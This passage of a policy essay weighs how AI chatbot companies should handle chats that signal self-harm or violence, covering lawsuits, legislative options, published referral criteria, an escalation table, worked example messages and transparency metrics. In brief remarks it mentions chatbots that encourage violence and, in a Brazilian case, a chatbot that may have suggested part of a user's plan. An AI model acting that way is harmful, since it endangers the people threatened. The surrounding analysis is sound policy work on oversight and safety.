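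The Florida State University case will test knowledge more directly, because nobody has shown that OpenAI's staff read the gunman's messages before the attack. A court could rule for OpenAI in that case and still find that it had a duty to warn in the Tumbler Ridge case. *Gavalas* may fall between the two, because the complaint alleges 38 flags but doesn't establish that a person read them. Lior thinks that many flags could be enough. If a court agrees, companies will have to decide how many flags they can leave unread without risking liability.

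### Three ways to write the law

A legislature could act before these rulings by imposing a duty to report, by permitting reports and protecting the companies that make them, or by requiring companies to publish the criteria they use.

Under a duty to report, legislators would set the threshold instead of the company, and the duty would help the police only if that threshold were a good one. Van Dort, who supports a mandatory law, concedes that it might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where a credible threat of imminent harm isn't clear. If a law had copied OpenAI's test, the same people would have had to make the same judgement in June 2025. A lower threshold might have produced a report, but also many more reports about people like the angry man in Namyangju.

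American law is now close to permission with immunity, if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS 2026) argues that it should, because courts have treated the information people send to websites as electronic communications for over 20 years. Judge Corley left the question open, so companies can't yet be sure which rules protect them. A new law could settle this by protecting any report made in good faith.

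Legislators would also have to decide whether to protect a company from lawsuits when it doesn't report a threat. If immunity covers only reports, a company worried about being sued will report whenever it is unsure. If immunity also covers decisions not to report, that pressure disappears, but Dave's family couldn't sue even if reviewers had read a clear threat and ignored it.

Geist prefers to start with disclosure. Companies would have to publish their standards and report each year, in aggregate, how often they give information to governments or police. If a standard then proved too strict, the government could work out uniform requirements. Geist thinks we should judge OpenAI by its procedures and whether it followed them. By that measure the company may have done nothing wrong in June 2025, so disclosure alone won't satisfy people who object to the threshold itself.

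In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Owen and Hayes (2026) share the worry about mandatory reporting, which they call a "last-resort mechanism". They go further and want companies to assess the risks of violence and self-harm before anyone is in immediate danger. An independent regulator would check the plans and could penalise the companies. Owen and Hayes accept OpenAI's concern that unannounced police visits could harm young people, but they don't think one company should settle that question alone. Earlier safety duties could reduce the number of dangerous conversations, especially those in which a chatbot encourages violence, but reviewers would still have to decide what to do about the rest.

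NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* combines some of these ideas. A company would have to maintain, publish and follow a policy on violent planning, but would have no general duty to monitor users. After human review, it would refer credible, specific and imminent threats to the authorities, and it could use its own judgment in less certain cases. Regulators would judge whether it had applied the policy in good faith. This would make the published policy enforceable. However, requiring a threat to be "specific" is stricter than OpenAI's test and could miss people who never type out a plan.

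| | Duty to report | Permission with immunity | Duty to disclose criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | Legislature or courts | Company | Company, in public |
| Reward for not looking | Strong if only actual knowledge counts | Weak | Weak, if the company must also say how much it reviews |
| Pressure to over-report | Strong | Some, if immunity covers only reports | Little |
| Risk of acting for the state | High if the law compels scanning | Lower, but encouragement can count | Low |
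| Claim for Dave's family | Possible after a missed report | None if immunity covers silence | Depends on negligence law |
| Likely result in June 2025 | A report, if the threshold were low enough | The same decision | The same decision, under a test that outsiders could have challenged |

Disclosure has the fewest side effects, and the other two designs need it to work well. As Christakis observes, companies make these decisions at scale and largely in private, and the public can see almost nothing of their criteria, volumes or error rates. A legislature that imposed a reporting threshold now would have to guess how many harmless people it would expose to the police. Companies can publish the facts their reviewers weigh without revealing how their software finds messages. Attackers might still study those criteria to avoid detection, but they can already avoid it by not making threats.

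Disclosure doesn't protect Dave if a company publishes a poor standard and follows it, so there is a good case for adding a duty as narrow as Lior's, which would apply only after trained reviewers had concluded that a user was seriously dangerous. If a company's own reviewers believed Colin was going to kill Dave, the company would be legally required to act. The duty would not change the threshold for reading chats or require companies to search for threats.

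## What would a consistent escalation policy contain?

A law requiring companies to publish their criteria, or to act once their reviewers find a serious danger, would work only as well as the policy those reviewers follow. None of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied has published one policy that covers both self-harm and threats to others.

A policy is consistent if reviewers ask the same questions about Ruth as about Colin, and treat them differently only where the harms of a step, its benefits or who should be contacted differ. The thresholds don't have to be equal, since police can protect Dave from Colin in a way they can't protect Ruth from herself.

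A company can check its policy for consistency by swapping self-harm and threats to others in each rule and asking what justifies any change. For example, Meta has a person read every flagged chat before it alerts a parent about self-harm. In its published rules on violence, Meta doesn't commit to having a person read a chat before it contacts the police. Contacting the police is the more serious step, but it has the weaker safeguard, and neither the harms nor the benefits explain why.

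### Eight criteria for telling the police

Cheon and colleagues start from the principle that a company should use a private chat only to answer the user. They accept that companies may scan and review chats to prevent abuse if they disclose how. They argue that a company must justify sending a chat to the state, and they propose eight criteria for that justification.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Rank |
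|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required |
| Imminence | The harm is about to happen | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | It is apparent which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive |
| Judgement | The decision rests on facts in the chat, a person makes it, and the company has published which facts count | Required |
| Recipient | Only risks to others go to the police | Recommended |
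| Minimal information | The company sends only what is necessary and discloses what types of information it sends | Required |
| Later use | The state separately controls any use of the chat to punish its writer | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Users know the criteria and procedure in advance, and hear of a referral once the risk has passed | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

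A company can't justify a referral that fails a required criterion. It can set aside a presumptive criterion only under an exception it has already published. A recommended criterion gives the user more protection, but a company can justify a referral that doesn't meet it.

The ranks partly reflect how far three sets of American rules agree: HIPAA, the emergency disclosure exception and California's rules for therapists. All three require serious harm, so severity is a required criterion. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that criterion is presumptive. All three also require imminence in some form, but Cheon and colleagues rank it as presumptive because a strict test would miss someone who is clearly preparing an attack but hasn't set a date.

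Cheon and colleagues would make an exception when the target or date is unknown. A company could still call the police if the chat showed concrete means and preparations, such as buying a weapon or scouting a location, and a human reviewer confirmed that the user intended to attack and had a realistic chance of doing it. They would handle lesser concerns through warnings, account restrictions and referrals to counselling.

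It is unclear whether this exception would have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025. Violent scenarios alone would not qualify. Even her alleged messages about guns and a shopping mall, if she had written them by then, might not have counted as preparation.

The criterion on later use addresses the problem in the Florida diary case, where the chat itself was the alleged crime. Cheon and colleagues borrow from an American rule that bars prosecutors from using drug treatment records against a patient without consent or a court order. A judge would review the case before the state could punish someone for what they had typed, and could ask whether the referral was justified and whether the user had done anything beyond typing. In Florida, a judge would have considered early on whether the woman had really bought a gun.

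### Where the criteria fall short

The criterion on who receives referrals is the weakest. Cheon and colleagues would keep self-harm cases away from the police and send them to crisis support or emergency services. But a call to emergency services may also bring the police, so a company that takes the criterion literally might call nobody even after Ruth has swallowed the pills. Cheon and colleagues would let companies publish conditions for exceptional referrals but don't suggest any for self-harm. A better rule would have the company ask for an ambulance or a crisis team first, and for the police only if nobody else can get there in time.

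None of the eight criteria separately covers how likely the harm is. Suppose Colin jokes that he'll strangle Dave at tonight's pub quiz. Taken literally, the message describes serious and imminent harm to an identifiable person. Only the reviewer's interpretation of the facts would prevent a report to the police, and the criteria include no guidance on how sure the reviewer should be. They also don't distinguish between a threat to one person and a threat to fifty.

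Telling users that they have been referred to the police should be more than a recommendation. Cheon and colleagues only recommend it, because none of the American rules they examined requires a company to tell the user unprompted. Canada's privacy law for businesses does require this after an emergency disclosure. Without notice, someone whose case the police dismissed may never learn that the police have a file on them, and so can't correct it.

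The study deliberately leaves out alerts to relatives and crisis services, which a complete policy also has to cover.

### A policy for each step

The table sets out one policy that would meet the consistency test. The last column gives the source for each part that has one. The other parts are inferences from the cases and the evidence.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Who learns what | Safeguard | Parts with a source |
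|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | Any sign of danger to the user or to others | Software | Nobody new | No accusation or diagnosis | Shared trigger and wording: California's AB 1988 |
| Human review | Possible serious harm to anyone, or milder signs that keep returning | Software, after a second check | A reviewer reads the relevant chats | Limited access and written reasons | Second check: Areias and colleagues. Limited access: OpenAI. Written reasons: AB 1988 |
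| Account restriction | Requests that could help an attack, or a fixation on violence | Software for a pause, a reviewer for a ban | Only the user | Appeal, and no ban before a decision on referral | Pause, ban and appeal: OpenAI |
| Contact alert | Serious concern about either danger | A reviewer | A parent or chosen contact gets a short notice | The reviewer checks that the contact is neither a target nor a threat | Alerts about self-harm: OpenAI and Meta |
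| Emergency services | Someone may die within hours and no milder step will reach them | A senior reviewer, with a clinician if time allows | Responders get a name, a location and urgent medical facts | Ambulance or crisis team first | Calls about suicidal adults: Meta's plan |
| Police referral | A serious threat to others that is likely enough for the number of people at risk, and is either imminent with an identifiable target or within the exception | Two reviewers, one trained in threat assessment | Police get the user's identity and the relevant excerpts, including the chatbot's replies | Published criteria and later notice | Severity, imminence, target, exception, minimal information and notice: Cheon and colleagues |

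California's AB 1988, a bill that would pause a chat after repeated signs of danger, comes closest to a shared rule for supportive replies. According to the California State Assembly, the April 2026 version would apply to any statement that reasonably indicated an "intent or desire" to harm oneself or others. The first such statement would bring only a warning, which would have to acknowledge the user's distress without judging them. During a pause, the company could not call it a punishment, diagnose the user, or give them a risk rating.

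That wording would suit Colin as well as Ruth, but the bill sends both to 988. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911*, a summary of the NYU proposal, also mentions 988 as a possible source of support in cases linked to a crisis. A question about Dave would help Colin more, as would a service for people afraid of what they might do, where one exists. Companies could build on the work of ThroughLine, which, Kaye reported for Reuters, already redirects users whom AI companies flag over domestic violence, though many of them are presumably victims.

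One system can handle both dangers and still respond differently to each. In the software that Areias and colleagues tested, a fast classifier first labels a message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. A slower model then checks whether each flagged message reflects exaggeration, metaphor or old events. If it confirms the risk, the chatbot gets instructions for that type of danger. The researchers estimated that this raised the chance that psychologists would judge a response appropriate from 62.9% to 88.5% with GPT-5-chat, and from 28.3% to 87.5% with the open model Qwen3.5-27B. These tests used simulated users, and the results may be worse with real ones.

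The reviewer should answer in writing whether the user is in danger and, separately, whether anyone else is. If there is too little information to tell, the chatbot could ask Colin what he meant. It should first remind him that staff may read his answer and may contact others if they think someone will get hurt. Some people will stop typing when they see this reminder, so a company should leave it out when an attack looks imminent and rely on a notice that every user sees when they sign up.

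Account restrictions should first block help with an attack and leave the rest of the service available. Before a permanent ban for violence, reviewers should record whether they considered telling the police and the reasons for their decision. The people who impose a ban can feel that they have resolved the problem, even though the person they were worried about is still angry.

Colin should be able to name his brother to receive contact alerts, but the company shouldn't send one if it's unclear from the chats whether the brother is safe to tell.

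The company should contact the emergency services about an adult only in a situation like Ruth's once she has taken the pills. If she had only written letters and named Monday, the company should not call, because her sister or a counsellor could still reach her. The trigger needs to be this narrow because people fear such calls even when they are rare. Transformer's *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* notes that some people avoid the 988 crisis line for this reason, although the line treats law enforcement as a last resort. A company that promises to make such calls only as a last resort should publish how often it has made them.

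A police referral should include what the chatbot wrote. Rijo reports that in the Brazilian case OpenAI cited as a success, the farmer's lawyer complains that investigators got his client's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies might show that the two were writing a story, or that the chatbot suggested part of the plan. Leaving them out protects nobody's privacy and can make a user look more dangerous than he is. The company should also pass on facts that suggest the threat is less serious, such as a later message saying that Colin has calmed down. Cheon and colleagues would require police to use legal process to get anything more, which would keep Colin's months of chats about his health out of the first report.

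The company should ask the police to warn Dave, and to confirm that they have done so.

### Minors, returning users and dangerous police

A company often has to guess a user's age. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published in August 2026, OpenAI gives the teenage version to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. Constantin writes that adults whom the software misjudges can prove their age through an outside company. A guess is good enough for choosing a more careful reply, because the mistake is easy to undo, but it is weaker grounds for contacting someone's family.

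When the user is clearly a minor, a lower threshold for contacting a parent makes sense. It should apply to violence too, without waiting until the company closes the account. But a parent isn't always a safe contact. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 17 when OpenAI banned her first account, and she later killed her mother. An alert in June 2025 might have led her mother to remove the guns from the house, or it might have started a fight. Reviewers should check whether a teenager describes a parent as violent or as a target. If so, they should instead contact a child protection service, or the police if the threat is serious enough.

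In cases of combined risk, the software must be able to give one message two labels. The system that Areias and colleagues tested allows only one. When the psychologists who checked it split evenly between self-harm and harm to others, the researchers counted the message as harm to others. That is the safer way to break a tie, but it would hide from responders that Peter is suicidal. A case with both labels should follow the stricter rule at each step. The police learn that Peter has threatened his family and may want to die, he still sees a crisis line, and his wife doesn't get the usual notice asking her to check in on him.

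If a banned user returns, reviewers need the file from the earlier account. They should reconsider a referral, because a person who keeps planning after a ban has shown persistence. But a novelist whose fiction was mistaken for planning could also have an old file linked to new accounts, so users should be able to challenge the file, and the company should delete it after a set period without new signs of danger.

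Some users live in countries where the police are a greater danger to them than the crisis is. Suicide is still a crime in a minority of countries, so a call meant to save Ruth could get her prosecuted there. Reporting a threat against an official may get a harmless user tortured. Cheon and colleagues found no company document that sets different criteria for different countries, and they recommend that companies disclose any differences. A sensible rule would bar self-harm referrals to the police where suicide is illegal, and require a specialist on the country to review every threat case where police abuse is common. The company should also consider where a report will end up, since in both the Brazilian and the South Korean case the FBI passed the report on to another country's authorities.

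People in countries with better police have similar fears. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that research and policymaking on crisis lines largely leave out the people who seek help, especially those from marginalised groups. The same is probably true of chatbots. Companies consult psychiatrists and police, and should also consult people whom a welfare check has helped or harmed.

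### Six messages under this policy

| Message | What the policy would do | Where current rules differ |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist asks for a chapter in which a clerk shoots his manager | Write it, without human review | Claude shows a helpline for fiction about suicide, but Anthropic describes no equivalent for violence |
| Colin, once, after a bad shift: "I could kill Dave" | Ask what happened and offer support | Anthropic's terms would allow a report to the police |
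| Colin: "Dave finishes at ten. I'm outside with the knife" | Call the police at once and ask them to warn Dave | OpenAI would also refer him; Google and xAI don't say who would be told |
| A user has bought a rifle and visited two malls, and says he will choose one "when I'm ready" | Refer him to the police under the exception | OpenAI's decision would depend on how its reviewers read "imminent" |
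| Ruth has written letters and chosen Monday | Offer a crisis line, review the chat and alert her sister | OpenAI would do much the same; Anthropic would show a helpline; Meta might send responders |
| Peter threatens to kill his family and himself | Call the police, tell them he is suicidal, and send his wife no ordinary alert | OpenAI would refer him only if reviewers noticed the threat to others |

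The man with the rifle is the hardest case, because nobody knows when he will be ready. Buying a rifle is legal in much of the United States, and many people who write violent fantasies own guns. But he has also stated an intention and visited possible targets. If the company waited for a date, he might never mention one. OpenAI's reviewers might call the police, since its criteria are flexible. The NYU proposal would leave the decision to the company, since the threat isn't specific.

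The policy would still miss some dangerous people. Stein-Erik Soelberg's published chats contained no threat, so on those chats alone he would have received a supportive reply and perhaps a human review. A threshold for contacting police that was low enough to include him would also have included a great many people with delusions who never hurt anyone.

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a recent case in Florida that resembles Peter's. In March, a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He said he would wait in a gym car park, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought three kinds of gun, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI reported him to the FBI.

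The police then found evidence that no reviewer could have had. 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today, reports that officers checked whether the woman was safe. She told them he had been harassing her by phone and online, and she had saved many of his messages. They arrested him in May, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation. So even if the guns were invented, the threat was part of a real pattern of stalking. Talking to her protected her and helped to show that the threat was credible, which is a good reason for companies to ask the police to start by talking to the person threatened.

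The case also shows two weaknesses. The file that reached the sheriff's office contained two months of his messages but, as in Brazil, none of ChatGPT's replies. It arrived in May, weeks after the deadline he had set in March. The news reports don't give the date of OpenAI's report to the FBI, so the company, the FBI or both could have caused the delay.

### What outsiders would need to see

OpenAI's Trust & transparency page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material for the first half of 2026 and 146 government requests for the content of users' data. OpenAI could also list the number of its own referrals to the police there. O'Leary promised Canada "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", which OpenAI could provide in its first Community Safety Report. According to Rijo, that report will include anonymised examples, but OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing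 how many chats ChatGPT ends automatically or how often it misjudges a user's age.

To let outsiders check the policy, a company would need to publish at least these figures, separately for self-harm and for threats to others:

- how many cases reached each step, by country where the numbers are large enough to protect users' identities
- how many referrals and emergency calls found a real danger, found none, or had no known outcome
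- how long cases took from flag to human review, and from review to action, including the slowest tenth
- how many users appealed against a restriction, and how many won
- how many banned users came back, and how long it took to find them

The outcomes of referrals would be the hardest to collect, because the police don't have to report back. A company could ask for a short reply to each one and publish the share of referrals that got a reply.

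These figures would reveal false alarms but few missed cases, because most of those are among the flags that reviewers dismissed and the chats that software never flagged. Outside clinicians and threat assessors could read a random sample of both, with names removed. They could use the scale from Areias and colleagues, whose psychologists rated each response as proper, too weak, too strong or absent. Those psychologists agreed only moderately, so several raters would need to judge each case, and the company should publish how often they disagreed.

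Publishing the number of referrals without their outcomes could make things worse. If the public took a high number as a sign of diligence, a company could improve its reputation by reporting more harmless people.

### Should an independent body sort the reports?

OpenAI's staff now decide which users to report, and the company has an interest in the result. Diab describes how, after Tumbler Ridge, some commentators suggested that companies instead send worrying cases to an independent "digital safety commission", where trained threat assessors would decide which cases to refer to the police. Van Dort's panel of experts would do a similar job. The Digital Safety Commission in Canada's Bill C-34 has almost the same name but would not sort individual cases.

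Diab thinks the body could reduce over-reporting and would make it clearer who was accountable for a decision. A single body would also see cases from every company, so it could notice that someone banned from ChatGPT was making the same threats on Grok. This last benefit is an inference rather than one Diab names, and it would require companies to share users' identities.

But Diab doesn't think such a body would solve the main problem, because it would still depend on companies scanning millions of private chats and judge people on fragments of text. Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each company and bring more mental health and police expertise into them. That would be quicker to arrange, but the company would still make the final decision and could abandon the standard when it became expensive.

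Access to other records could answer part of Diab's objection. A body that could lawfully see both the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats and the police records on her might have recognised the danger. But it would also hold a state file linking people's private confessions to their police and medical histories, which many users would fear more than a company's reviewers. If a legislature created such a body, it should let the body search other records only in cases that a company's reviewers have already found serious, and require it to delete the cases it dismisses.

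When Colin is outside with a knife, the company should call the police directly, because involving a second office would only add delay. In the case of the June 2025 account, reviewers disagreed, nobody had named a date, and there was time to ask someone else. An independent body would be most useful for cases like that. The company would have to send it any case in which a trained reviewer had recommended a referral and a manager had refused.
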